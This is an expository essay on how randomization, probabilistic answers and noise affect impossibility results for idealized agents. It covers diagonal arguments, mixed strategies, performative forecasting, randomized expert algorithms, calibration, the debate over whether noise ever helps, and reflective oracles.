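# Can noise and randomization dissolve impossibility results for idealized agents?

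## What the impossibility results say, and how chance can enter them

An idealized agent is a reasoner that theorists define by what perfect rationality would require, wholly or largely ignoring limits on computing time and memory. Economics, statistics and computer science all use such agents. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe the standard one, the perfect Bayesian reasoner. It may be unsure which possible world is the real one, but it can deduce exactly what each of its available actions would cause in any given world. The idealization is a first approximation that is easy to calculate with, and nobody thinks real people or machines are like this.

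Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a well-known, fully specified example. It considers every computable environment that could produce its observations, gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under that weighting. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to a video-game player who can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

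A family of theorems shows that a perfectly rational or perfectly informed agent cannot exist, because it would have to predict itself, predict other agents like itself, or compute something no program can compute. Some of these results no longer hold if the agent can randomize its choices, hold probabilities instead of certainties, or live in a slightly noisy world. Others hold unchanged, and a few arise only because of noise. Telling these cases apart requires looking at how the proofs work, and many of the proofs share a single mechanism.

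### A program that contradicts its predictor

Suppose there is a predictor P that takes the code of any program, always halts, and returns 0 or 1, and that its answer is correct whenever the given program prints 0 or 1. Let D be a program that obtains its own code (which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible), runs P on that code, and prints the digit P did not return. P is then wrong about D, so no such P exists. An impossibility proof like this, which constructs an object that does the opposite of what is predicted for it, is called a diagonal argument.

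The proof works however well P is written. The obvious way to predict a program is to run it and wait for its output, but here this never produces a digit, because P runs D, D runs P, P runs D again, and so on.

The most famous argument of this kind concerns the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program will ever stop. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual proof. Suppose a subroutine decides halting. We can then write a program q that takes a program p as input, uses the subroutine to check whether p would halt when run on its own code, then loops forever if p would halt and halts if p would not. When q is run on its own code, it halts exactly if it does not halt, so no such subroutine can exist. The argument works for essentially any notion of computability, including oracle machines, which are programs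 that may consult an outside device for answers no ordinary program could compute. Alan Turing usually gets the credit, but his 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem nor this proof. Stephen Kleene printed the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. The attributions that Hamkins and Nenu collect include a gloss by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that fits the idealized agent well. He says that perfect introspection is impossible, because with it you could find out what you will do in ten seconds and then do something else.

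Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, follows the mathematician F. William Lawvere in reducing all such proofs to one argument. It starts with a table whose rows and columns carry the same labels, with entry f(s, t) in row s and column t, and a map α that changes every possible entry, so that α(y) never equals y. Applying α to each diagonal entry gives a new column, g(t) = α(f(t, t)). If g were already in the table as column t₀, then f(t₀, t₀) = g(t₀) = α(f(t₀, t₀)), so α would leave an entry unchanged, which contradicts its definition. So g is not in the table. Cantor's theorem on infinite sets, Russell's paradox and the halting problem are all instances of this argument.

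The argument therefore depends on whether α has a fixed point, a value that it sends to itself. The swap of 0 and 1 has none. Letting P also return a third answer, "undetermined", does not guarantee one, because the map that sends 1 to 0 and both 0 and "undetermined" to 1 still changes every value. Yanofsky uses this map for a strengthened version of the liar paradox. Every set with two or more members has some map to itself without a fixed point, so adding answers helps only if something also restricts which maps can occur.

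### Matching Pennies with open source code

The same structure appears between two agents, even when neither is designed to be paradoxical. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each knows the world's exact initial state, including the other's source code.

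Suppose that both players predict correctly. If the first is going to play heads, the second foresees this and plays tails. The first foresees that and switches to tails, so the second switches to heads, and the first returns to heads. None of the four combinations is stable. The first player copies the predicted move and the second inverts it, and copying followed by inverting is the same swap of 0 and 1 as before.

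Unlimited computing power does not help, because it only speeds up computations that would eventually finish. If each player simulates the other, the result is the same endless loop as with P and D. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore, who wrote in 1987 that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but cannot do so and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

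A halting oracle, a device that correctly settles whether any ordinary program halts, does not solve the prediction problem for both players either. A player with this oracle can predict an ordinary program, but an equal opponent has the oracle too, and the oracle's answers do not cover programs that consult it. One can define a stronger oracle for those programs, and a still stronger one for programs that use the second. Demski and Garrabrant describe the resulting hierarchy, in which machines of each type can answer questions about the types below but never about their own. Superior power can therefore solve the prediction problem for at most one of the two players. AIXI has the same limitation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is more powerful than any environment among its hypotheses, so those hypotheses exclude any world that contains a second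 AIXI, and theorems that assume the true environment is among them do not apply there.

### One half as an answer

Now let P report a number x, the probability that D will print 1, and let D respond by tossing a coin that yields 1 with probability 1 − x. If P reports 0.7, the true probability is 0.3, so the report is wrong. If P reports 0.5, the true probability is also 0.5, and the report is correct. Swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point, but the map from x to 1 − x on the whole interval from 0 to 1 has the fixed point 0.5.

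Game theory repairs Matching Pennies in the same way. A player with a mixed strategy draws each action at random from a chosen probability distribution. If the second player plays heads with probability q, the first player wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. At q = 0.6, the first player would always play heads, and the second would then do better by always playing tails. The first player has no reason to prefer either side only when q = 0.5, and the same reasoning holds with the roles exchanged. When both play heads with probability 0.5, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only their own strategy. Each player then wins half the rounds on average, even if they know the other's strategy exactly.

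Probabilities alone do not guarantee this kind of repair. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a stylized example from epidemic forecasting in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A forecaster publishes the probability of many infections. The authorities impose distancing if the forecast is above 0.5, and distancing always keeps infections low. The true probability of many infections is therefore 1 if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0 if it is higher, so no probability the forecaster can publish is correct.

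This case differs from the coin-tossing D because the distancing rule has a jump. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for every continuous map of a closed, bounded, convex set to itself (a convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points). On the interval from 0 to 1, the graph of such a map is an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where output equals input. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used this theorem to argue that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. The argument needs the reaction to be continuous. The distancing rule drops from 1 to 0 as the forecast passes one half, so its graph jumps across the diagonal without meeting it.

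Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to maps that assign each point a set of permitted values instead of a single value. Each set must be non-empty and convex, and the graph must contain its limit points. To meet these conditions, the distancing rule must permit every probability of infection from 0 to 1 when the forecast is exactly 0.5. The forecast 0.5 is then a fixed point, because 0.5 is among the values permitted there. If the rule permits only 0 and 1 at that forecast, there is again no fixed point.

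In a game, this permission requires no extra assumption. If a player is exactly indifferent between heads and tails, every mixture of the two is a best response, and this is how Kakutani's theorem yields a Nash equilibrium in every finite game. In the epidemic example, the authorities would actually have to decide by a fair coin when the forecast is exactly one half. Reflective oracles, devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device, need the same permission in borderline cases, and so does a sentence that says its own probability is below one half.

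Even when a fixed point exists, a forecaster may not report it. Forecasters are often paid by a strictly proper scoring rule, under which only the true probability maximizes expected pay, provided the forecast does not affect the event. Suppose instead that a forecast of x makes the chance of the event 0.2 + 0.5x. The only fixed point is 0.4. If the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, the expected penalty is 0.2 + 0.1x. This is lowest for a forecast of 0, although the event would then have a 0.2 chance of happening. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases in which a fixed point exists but another forecast has the highest expected pay. Under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the highest expected pay is almost surely not a fixed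 point.

Boeken and colleagues resolve the epidemic example without chance by asking for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. The correct answers are 0 and 1, and they stay correct whatever the authorities do, because the published numbers affect infections only through the authorities' decision about distancing.

### Computable, and computable in the limit

Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems show that a fixed point exists, but not that any program can find it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of computability. A function is computable if some program returns its exact value and stops. It is estimable if a program can approximate the value to within any error chosen in advance. It is lower semicomputable if a program's approximations rise towards the value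 from below. It is limit-computable if a program's successive guesses converge to the value, though one never knows how close the current guess is.

The halting problem illustrates the weakest level, limit-computability. A procedure can run the program in question, guess "never halts" while the program is running, and switch to "halts" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is right in the end, so halting is limit-computable, although it is not computable. But nobody can tell in general whether a current guess of "never halts" is final. A limit-computable agent therefore comes with a procedure that converges on the right answer, but one can't rely on it to get there by a deadline. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the version of AIXI built on reflective oracles has a randomized algorithm that improves its answer the longer it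 runs, but considers the model's assumption of unbounded computation a serious limitation.

### Three things called noise

Noise can mean a coin the agent tosses, a probability the agent assigns, or a random disturbance of the world or of the input. The proofs use these three in different ways.

The coin changes what the agent does. In Matching Pennies, the coin must be private, meaning that nobody else can see or predict its outcome before the agent acts. A pseudo-random number generator in the source code would be useless, since an opponent with the code and the starting value can compute the same sequence.

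An agent may assign a probability to something that is not random. Someone who has not yet multiplied two large numbers can give probability one tenth to the middle digit of the product being 7, even though arithmetic fixes that digit. The classical Bayesian ideal rules out such a state because, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, it assumes the agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Allowing probabilities as answers gives the agent more possible answers but does not change how anyone else behaves, which is why it did not solve the epidemic forecaster's problem.

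A disturbance comes from outside, so no agent has to choose it. If the authorities misread the forecast by a small random error, spread evenly between −0.01 and +0.01, the probability that they act rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 0.49 to 1 at a forecast of 0.51, instead of jumping. Because the response is now continuous, Brouwer's theorem applies, and a forecast of 0.5 is correct without anybody tossing a coin at the tie. Disturbances can sometimes replace deliberate randomization in games too. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that mixed equilibria can arise among players who never randomize, if small variations in each player's payoffs are known only to that player.

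To judge any proposed repair, it helps to ask which premise of the theorem the noise removes, whether the agent reaches the original goal or only a weaker one, and what drawbacks the repair has.

The second is the easiest to overlook, because a weaker goal often keeps the old name. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence them. This does not refute the epidemic example, because "accurately" here refers to a weaker standard called outcome indistinguishability. Forecasts meet it if a chosen collection of tests cannot tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random according to the forecasts. A sequence of forecasts can do so even if none of them equals the true probability.

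For the program D, the coin removes the premise that D's code and P's answer together determine the digit. P now reaches a weaker goal than the original, because it gives only the odds of the digit and can do no better than guess on any particular run. Even this requires a coin that P cannot foresee and a D that responds smoothly to the reported number. If D prints 1 whenever the report is 0.5 or less, and 0 otherwise, every report is still wrong.

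## Coins an opponent cannot see, and coins that tell copies apart

In Matching Pennies, a player who flips a private coin wins half the rounds on average, however clever the opponent is. A similar guarantee exists for prediction, even when an opponent chooses the events. Suppose a predictor must say each day whether it will rain, using yes-or-no forecasts from N experts. The predictor knows nothing about how good the experts are or what causes the weather. If every expert is useless, nobody can expect the predictor to do well, so theorists measure its regret, which is how many more mistakes it made than the best single expert in hindsight.

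Suppose the opponent controls the weather and knows the predictor's program. If the program is deterministic, the opponent can run it, see its prediction and produce the opposite weather, so the predictor errs in all T rounds. Suppose also that there are two experts, one who always forecasts rain and one who always forecasts a dry day. Exactly one of them errs each day, so together they make T mistakes, and the better one makes at most T/2. The predictor's regret is therefore at least T/2. This is the diagonal argument again, with the weather in the role of the program D.

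### Following experts at random

The weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1989, is a good deterministic method for this problem. Every expert starts with weight 1. The predictor chooses the forecast with more total weight, then halves the weight of each expert who was wrong. Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) gives the proofs for this algorithm and its randomized version, following a survey by Avrim Blum.

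Suppose the best expert makes m mistakes and the predictor makes M. Whenever the predictor errs, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls by at least a quarter. The total starts at N, so it ends at no more than N(3/4)^M, and it cannot end below (1/2)^m, the best expert's final weight. Taking logarithms gives M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ N). For 1,000 rounds, two experts and m = 500, the bound is 1,207 mistakes, which is more than the number of rounds, so it does not rule out an opponent who makes the predictor err in every round.

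The randomized version draws one expert each day, with probability proportional to weight, and repeats that expert's forecast. Let F_t be the share of the weight on wrong experts in round t. This is also the chance that the predictor errs in that round, so its expected number of mistakes is the sum of the F_t. Halving the wrong weights multiplies the total by 1 − F_t/2. The final total is still at least (1/2)^m, so

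(1/2)^m ≤ N · (1 − F_1/2)(1 − F_2/2) … (1 − F_T/2).

Since ln(1 − x) is at most −x, taking logarithms shows that the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln N, which is about 695 in the example.

The predictor gets a better bound with a gentler penalty. If it multiplies the wrong weights by 1 − ε instead of one half, the same steps give at most (1 + ε)m + (ln N)/ε expected mistakes, for any ε up to one half. Because m is at most T, the expected regret is at most εT + (ln N)/ε. Setting ε = √(ln N / T) makes this bound 2√(T ln N). For T = 1,000 and N = 2, ε is about 0.026 and the expected regret is at most 53, so an opponent who could force 1,000 mistakes can now force at most 553 on average. Over a million rounds with the same N, the expected regret per round is below 0.002.

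More careful proofs lower the figure of 53 to about 19, but no proof can remove the square root. If a fair coin decides the weather, every predictor makes 500 mistakes on average in 1,000 rounds, while the better of the two constant experts, picked in hindsight, makes only about 487.

The opponent may know the program, the weights and every past draw. The bound on the sum of the F_t holds for every sequence of weather, so the opponent gains nothing by reacting to earlier draws. But the opponent must choose the weather before seeing the current draw. If it sees the draw first, the predictor again makes 1,000 mistakes.

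The scoring can also make the coin unnecessary. Suppose a predictor that announces "60 percent rain" loses 0.4 points if it rains and 0.6 if it doesn't. This is exactly what a randomized predictor with the same weights would lose on average. Even an opponent who sees the announcement in advance can't push the predictor's regret above the bound, because an announcement of 50 percent loses half a point either way.

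### Calibration with a coin, and without one

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. Dawid's counterexample repeats the epidemic forecaster's problem daily, with rain exactly when the forecast is 50 percent or less. For any given forecast, it then rains on either all or none of the days, so the frequency of rain differs from the forecast by at least 50 percentage points.

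Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster with a private coin can be calibrated, to within any chosen margin, whatever the opponent does. Foster published a short proof a year later that gives an explicit method. The forecaster announces only values on a grid, say tenths. For each value, it tracks the difference between the number of rainy days and the number predicted on the days it announced that value, allowing an error of half a grid step per day. If the error for some value is within this tolerance, the forecaster announces that value. Otherwise, two neighbouring values must exist where the lower has been too low and the upper too high, because 0 can never be too high a forecast and 1 can never be too low. The forecaster chooses between these two by tossing a biased coin.

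Suppose the forecaster announced 0.4 on 100 days and 60 of them were rainy. That is 20 more than forecast, and the tolerance is 5, so the excess is 15. It also announced 0.5 on 100 days, of which 40 were rainy. That is 10 fewer than forecast, so the excess is 5 in the other direction. It now announces 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4. Rain would raise the first excess by 0.55 if it announces 0.4, or lower the second by 0.55 if it announces 0.5. A dry day would lower the first by 0.45 or raise the second by 0.45. Since 15 × 1/4 equals 5 × 3/4, the opponent's choice has no effect, to first order, on the expected sum of the squared excesses. That sum therefore grows at most in proportion to T, so the excesses grow only like the square root of T and become negligible as a share of all days.

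The forecaster achieves this without learning anything about the weather, which shows that calibration is a weak requirement. If it rains every second day, someone who announces a 0.5 chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated.

Foster and the game theorist Sergiu Hart later removed the need for a coin by changing the test. The original test treats forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 as unrelated. Their continuous version pools nearby forecasts, with weights that decrease gradually with distance. A deterministic forecaster can pass it even if the opponent hears each forecast before choosing the weather.

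For a single yes-or-no event, the forecaster considers each candidate forecast p and adds up the past errors (the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the forecast) of all forecasts near p, weighted by closeness. This sum changes continuously with p. If it is zero for some p, the forecaster announces that p. If it is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 1, and if it is negative everywhere, 0. By Brouwer's theorem, one of these three cases always holds. Whatever the outcome, the new error does not push the existing imbalance further in the same direction.

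Against Dawid's opponent, such forecasts end up clustered around 0.5. It rains after forecasts at or below 0.5 and stays dry after forecasts above it, but when the forecasts are pooled, they match how often it rains.

The softened test does not protect people who use the forecasts with a sharp threshold. A listener who takes an umbrella exactly when the forecast exceeds 0.5 gets wet on every rainy day and carries the umbrella on every dry one. Foster and Vohra's randomized forecaster protects this listener because it is calibrated on the days when the forecast exceeds 0.5, considered separately. A softened test can therefore replace randomization, but only for people whose response to a forecast changes gradually. Logical inductors, programs that price mathematical sentences as if they were bets, rely on a similar restriction to continuous betting strategies.

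### Two copies and an absent-minded driver

A coin can be useful even when there is no opponent. Suppose someone puts two copies of a program in separate rooms with identical inputs, and rewards both if they output different bits. A deterministic program outputs the same bit in both rooms and never wins. If each copy tosses its own coin, the copies win half the time.

If the copies learn of a tie and may try again, they need two rounds on average, and the chance that they are still tied after twenty rounds is about one in a million. Computer scientists call this symmetry breaking. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical deterministic processors connected in a ring cannot in general choose a leader, because they all do the same thing. They can choose one if each processor can flip coins and knows how many processors are in the ring.

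The copies need separate coins, since a single coin that both read would leave them identical, but the coins need not be secret. Different serial numbers would work better than coins, because the copy with the lower number could output 0 and the other 1, and they would win every time, though serial numbers would not help against the opponent who controls the weather.

The absent-minded driver problem, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, has the same structure within one person. A driver's route has two intersections that look alike, and at the second he cannot remember whether he has already passed the first. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p)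 + p². This is highest at p = 2/3, so he should exit with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

He must toss the coin again at each intersection. If he tossed it once before leaving and followed the result throughout, he would only be choosing at random between payoffs of 0 and 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver seems to have a reason to change his plan once he is on the road. If he follows the plan, he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. On arriving at an intersection, he might therefore believe with probability 3/5 that it is the first. If he uses this belief to choose a new p for the whole trip, he chooses 1/3 instead of 2/3. Robert Aumann, Hart and Motty Perry replied that he controls only the choice in front of him, and should take what he does at the other intersection as given. Continuing is then worth 2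 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, or 8/5 on average. Exiting is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, which also averages 8/5. He is indifferent between the two, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

### The case against noise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, has long argued that noise is never a real source of improvement. *Re: the virtues of noise*, an early mailing-list post, says that a fundamental algorithmic gain from noise would violate the second law of thermodynamics. He makes the argument more fully in *Worse Than Random* (2008).

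Its main example is a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. An algorithm that repeatedly enters 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never open it, so entering random combinations is much better. But randomness helps only because the lock's combination stays the same, which makes repeating a failed attempt pointless. Someone who knows this can do even better by trying the combinations in order. That takes about 80,000 attempts on average and never more than 160,000, while random guessing with repeats takes 160,000 on average and has no upper limit. Yudkowsky argues that, in general, if you know enough to see that a deterministic method is worse than random, you can use the same knowledge to build a deterministic method that is better than random. He allows exceptions for adversaries and for cases where using all the available knowledge would take too much computation.

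Suppose problems arrive with known probabilities. A randomized rule can usually be described as a lottery over deterministic rules, so its expected loss is an average of theirs, and at least one of them must do as well as that average. This theorem is why a Bayesian with a definite prior never needs to randomize. Abraham Wald built statistical decision theory around such comparisons between rules in the 1940s.

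In 1977 Andrew Yao applied the same reasoning and von Neumann's minimax theorem to algorithms. He showed that the best expected cost a randomized algorithm can guarantee on its worst input equals the expected cost of the best deterministic algorithm on the hardest probability distribution of inputs. In Matching Pennies, both values are one half, because a deterministic player also wins half the time against an opponent who tosses a fair coin.

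In the expert problem, Yudkowsky traces the advantage of randomizing to the assumption that the opponent can foresee everything except the random bits. If we record a string of quantum noise and give one copy to the predictor and another to the opponent, the predictor's choices are exactly as random as before, but the better bound no longer holds. This argument is correct, and it shows that the advantage comes from secrecy. Yudkowsky also predicts that the deterministic version will do better on ordinary problems. If 70 percent of cards are blue, always guessing blue is right 70 percent of the time, while guessing blue with probability 0.7 is right only 58 percent of the time. A reader of the essay simulated experts who err independently, and the randomized version did worse on average.

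Another of Yudkowsky's objections fails here. He argues that a smaller upper bound on one algorithm's errors does not make it better, since someone may later find a better bound for the other. That is true in general, but the existence of an opponent who inverts each prediction establishes a lower bound on the worst-case errors of every deterministic predictor, so no future proof can bring a deterministic predictor's worst-case bound down to the randomized algorithm's.

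### Why assume the worst?

In the discussion below *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson accepted that randomness never helps when the distribution of inputs is fixed, but gave an example where the distribution isn't fixed and randomness does help. Exactly n/4 of a string's n bits are ones, all in the same half, and the task is to find which half. A deterministic algorithm may have to read n/4 + 1 bits before it finds a one, which is 250,001 bits for a string of a million. An algorithm that reads positions at random has a one in four chance of finding a one each time, so it needs four readings on average.

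Aaronson's average is over the algorithm's own coin tosses, and it applies to every input, including the worst. Several readers objected that he was comparing a worst case with an average, and an average over inputs would indeed remove the difference. If the string is itself random, a fixed order that alternates between the halves needs three or four readings on average, as we would expect from Wald's argument.

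The two sides agree on the mathematics and disagree about whether to assume a probability distribution over inputs. Yudkowsky thinks that designers should work with their actual beliefs about the inputs, and that planning for a mind-reading enemy is a mistake when there isn't one. Aaronson answers that people who write a program usually have very little idea of what inputs it will get. He favors a guarantee that holds for every input because it spares them a risky assumption, not because he believes an adversary is choosing the inputs.

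Ordinary software gives Aaronson's side a good deal of support. The sorting method quicksort repeatedly picks one item, the pivot, and splits the list into smaller and larger items. If it always picks the first item, sorting a list of a million items that is already in order takes about 500 billion comparisons. With random pivots, it takes about 25 million on average for any list of a million different items. Sorted lists are common even when no opponent chooses the input. A programmer who expects them can choose the pivot differently, as Yudkowsky's principle suggests, but someone writing a component for other people's programs cannot foresee every regularity in their data. The component also cannot check a condition on the distribution of its inputs by looking at one input.

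A reader's comment below the essay makes a more theoretical point that matters for agents like AIXI, whose prior favours short programs. The worst input for a short deterministic program has a short description ("the worst input for this program"), so such a prior gives it non-negligible probability. Planning for the average case is then close to planning for the worst case. Some deterministic rule still does as well as the coin, which is consistent with Wald, but that rule may need a long, patternless string written into it, which amounts to tossing the coins in advance.

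Wald's argument also concerns a single decision-maker with a single measure of success. Suppose instead that a seller values a painting at $600, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $400. No ordinary sale is possible. If the buyer pays $400 for a 50 percent chance of getting the painting, each of them gains $100 on average. Both outcomes were available without a coin, but the seller would have refused to sell the painting for $400, and the buyer would have refused to pay $400 for nothing.

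### Coins in place of memory

*Worse Than Random* makes exceptions for adversaries and hard computations, but neither exception covers the two copies or the absent-minded driver. Those problems involve no adversary and no hard computation, and the probabilities are known, yet every deterministic rule does worse than a coin. Wald's argument fails there because the randomized rule is not a lottery over deterministic rules. A lottery would pick one program and install it in both rooms, or pick one habit and apply it at both intersections. One can still defend Yudkowsky's principle by treating the coin as an extra input that happens to differ between rooms or intersections. That description is fair, but the principle then no longer implies that an agent should do without the coin.

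The philosopher Thomas Icard uses this gap to make a general case for randomizing in *Why Be Random?* (2021). He sets aside situations in which the state of the world depends on the agent's choice, such as when an opponent learns the agent's strategy or a predictor penalizes tossing a coin. Two reasons to randomize remain. First, an agent may have to act before it has time to work out a sensible prior, and a randomized option may then look best. Second, an agent may have limited memory, which is a reason to randomize even if the agent is perfectly rational in every other way.

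Suppose a coin lands heads either 99 percent or 90 percent of the time, with equal prior probability, and an agent watching the tosses must keep a current guess about which. The agent has only two memory states, one for each guess. One rule is to start with "99 percent" and switch permanently to "90 percent" at the first tails. This rule is right about 68 percent of the time after 100 tosses, but hardly better than chance after 500, because by then the coin will almost certainly have landed tails at least once, whichever bias it has. Another rule is to guess "99 percent" whenever the latest toss is heads and "90 percent" whenever it is tails, which is right 54.5 percent of the time.

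Now suppose the agent switches back from "90 percent" to "99 percent" with a probability of about 0.03 whenever it sees heads. After the first few dozen tosses, it is right about 77 percent of the time, no matter how long the sequence gets. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover proved around 1970 that this is the best a two-state machine can do. A deterministic machine would need to count heads to time the switch back, and it has no memory left for counting. The random switch happens after about 30 heads on average, so the agent doesn't need to count.

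Icard also gives the example of a driver who will meet 35 stop signs. Ignoring a sign carries a 10 percent risk of a fine of 20, and stopping K times costs 1.1^K in wear on the car. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip 3, at an expected cost of 27.1, but this requires keeping count. Without memory, always stopping costs 28.1 and always skipping costs an expected 70. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of 27.4, so randomizing achieves most of the saving that memory would allow.

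Another of Icard's examples belongs with the worst-case arguments instead. A restaurant owner wants to estimate how many different customers came in during a year, without keeping a list. The owner can randomly pick a formula that assigns every possible customer a number between 0 and 1, and then store only the smallest number seen so far. Repeat visits don't change this number, which is typically around 1/k when there are k different customers. No deterministic method with so little memory works for every stream of customers. But the owner picks the formula only once, at the start, so the method is a lottery over deterministic ones. If the owner knew the probabilities of the different streams, some fixed formula would do just as well.

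Some evidence suggests that animals use randomness in place of memory. In experiments that Icard describes, pigeons pecked a left or a right key and got more food the more evenly they produced all short sequences of a given length. They learned the best pattern for single pecks, which is to alternate, and for pairs, which is left-left-right-right. For triples, the shortest perfect pattern has eight pecks, and no pigeon found it. Almost all came to peck in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from coin tossing.

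### How hard it is to do without the coin

Wald's argument proves that a good deterministic rule exists, but gives no efficient way to find it. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom both Yudkowsky and Icard cite, held that every randomized method has a better deterministic counterpart that takes more thought. Complexity theorists ask how much more, and the best-known version of their question is whether P equals BPP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. BPP is defined in the same way for programs that may toss coins, provided they answer every input correctly with high probability. Most researchers expect the two to be equal. Aaronson does too, and he likes to remove randomness where he can, but he told Yudkowsky that removing it is hard work and does not always succeed.

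Two results from 2026 bear out both the hope and the difficulty. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a fast deterministic parallel method for deciding whether two groups of people can all pair off with willing partners. Researchers already had fast parallel methods that used randomness in the 1980s, and whether a deterministic one existed had been an open question since then. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released a proof that coins are unnecessary for yes-or-no problems when memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This had been widely expected but not proved when Icard wrote. A version in the proof-checking language Lean followed within days, according to *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

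The result on memory does not contradict Icard. The deterministic program in that theorem can reread its input, and it may use several times as much memory as the randomized program it replaces, but Icard's two-state agent sees each toss only once and cannot add a third state.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, is pursuing a version of Jaynes's claim for neural networks. Researchers usually estimate a network's average behaviour by running it on random inputs. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every network has a short explanation of its structure, and that a method using this explanation instead of sampling can estimate the average at least as accurately in the same time. The gain could be large when the behaviour is rare. If a network fails only when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million, sampling needs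 about 10^18 runs to find the failure rate. Estimating the three chances separately and multiplying them takes about three million runs. ARC has methods that match sampling for some random structures, such as the region where many randomly chosen half-spaces overlap. The basic conjecture requires only that the explanation exist. A stronger form adds that finding it should take at most a constant factor longer than training the network.

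## Agents that predict one another: reflective oracles and randomly stopped simulation

In Matching Pennies with open source code, two equally powerful programs could not both predict each other, because each simulation started another. Such players can play stably by using mixed strategies, but this doesn't explain how a program could arrive at one by reasoning about an opponent that is reasoning about it. Classical game theory avoids the problem by listing the players separately from the rest of the world and assuming they play an equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that treat an opponent as part of the environment, like a rock or a cloud. Their solution is an oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle.

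### What a reflective oracle answers

The programs may toss coins with any rational probability of heads, and they may query an oracle O. A query (M, p) names a program M, which must halt with probability 1 and return 0 or 1, and a rational number p between 0 and 1. It asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1 with certainty.
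- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. M may consult O, so the right answers can depend on the oracle's behaviour. The oracle draws a new answer on each call, even when the query is the same. A table giving the probability of answer 1 for each query therefore describes an oracle completely.

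Now suppose M asks O whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, M returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q is greater than 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 with certainty, so 1 − q = 0, a contradiction. If 1 − q is less than 1/2, the oracle must answer 0 with certainty, so 1 − q = 1, also a contradiction. That leaves q = 1/2, which is consistent because the oracle may randomize when M returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2. So every reflective oracle must answer this query with 0 or 1 with equal probability. With a threshold of 0.7, the same reasoning forces the oracle to answer 1 with probability 0.3.

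### Why such an oracle exists

We still have to show that one table can satisfy the conditions for all programs at once. Fallenstein and colleagues start with two tables. The first gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the second gives the probability that each program returns 1. Any such pair determines a set of permitted revisions. In the revised first table, the entry for (M, p) must be 1 if M's value in the second table is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the value equals p, the entry may be any number from 0 to 1.

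The revised value for a program depends on its first step. If the program halts, the value is its output. If it performs an ordinary computing step, the value is that of the program that remains. If it tosses a coin, the value is the average of the values of the two possible continuations, and if it consults the oracle, that average is weighted by the first table. A pair of tables describes a reflective oracle if it is among its own permitted revisions.

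An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. Each set of permitted revisions is convex, as the theorem requires, because every probability is allowed at a tie. The proof also covers programs that may run forever. The oracle assigns each of these programs a value between the probability that it returns 1 and the probability that it does not return 0.

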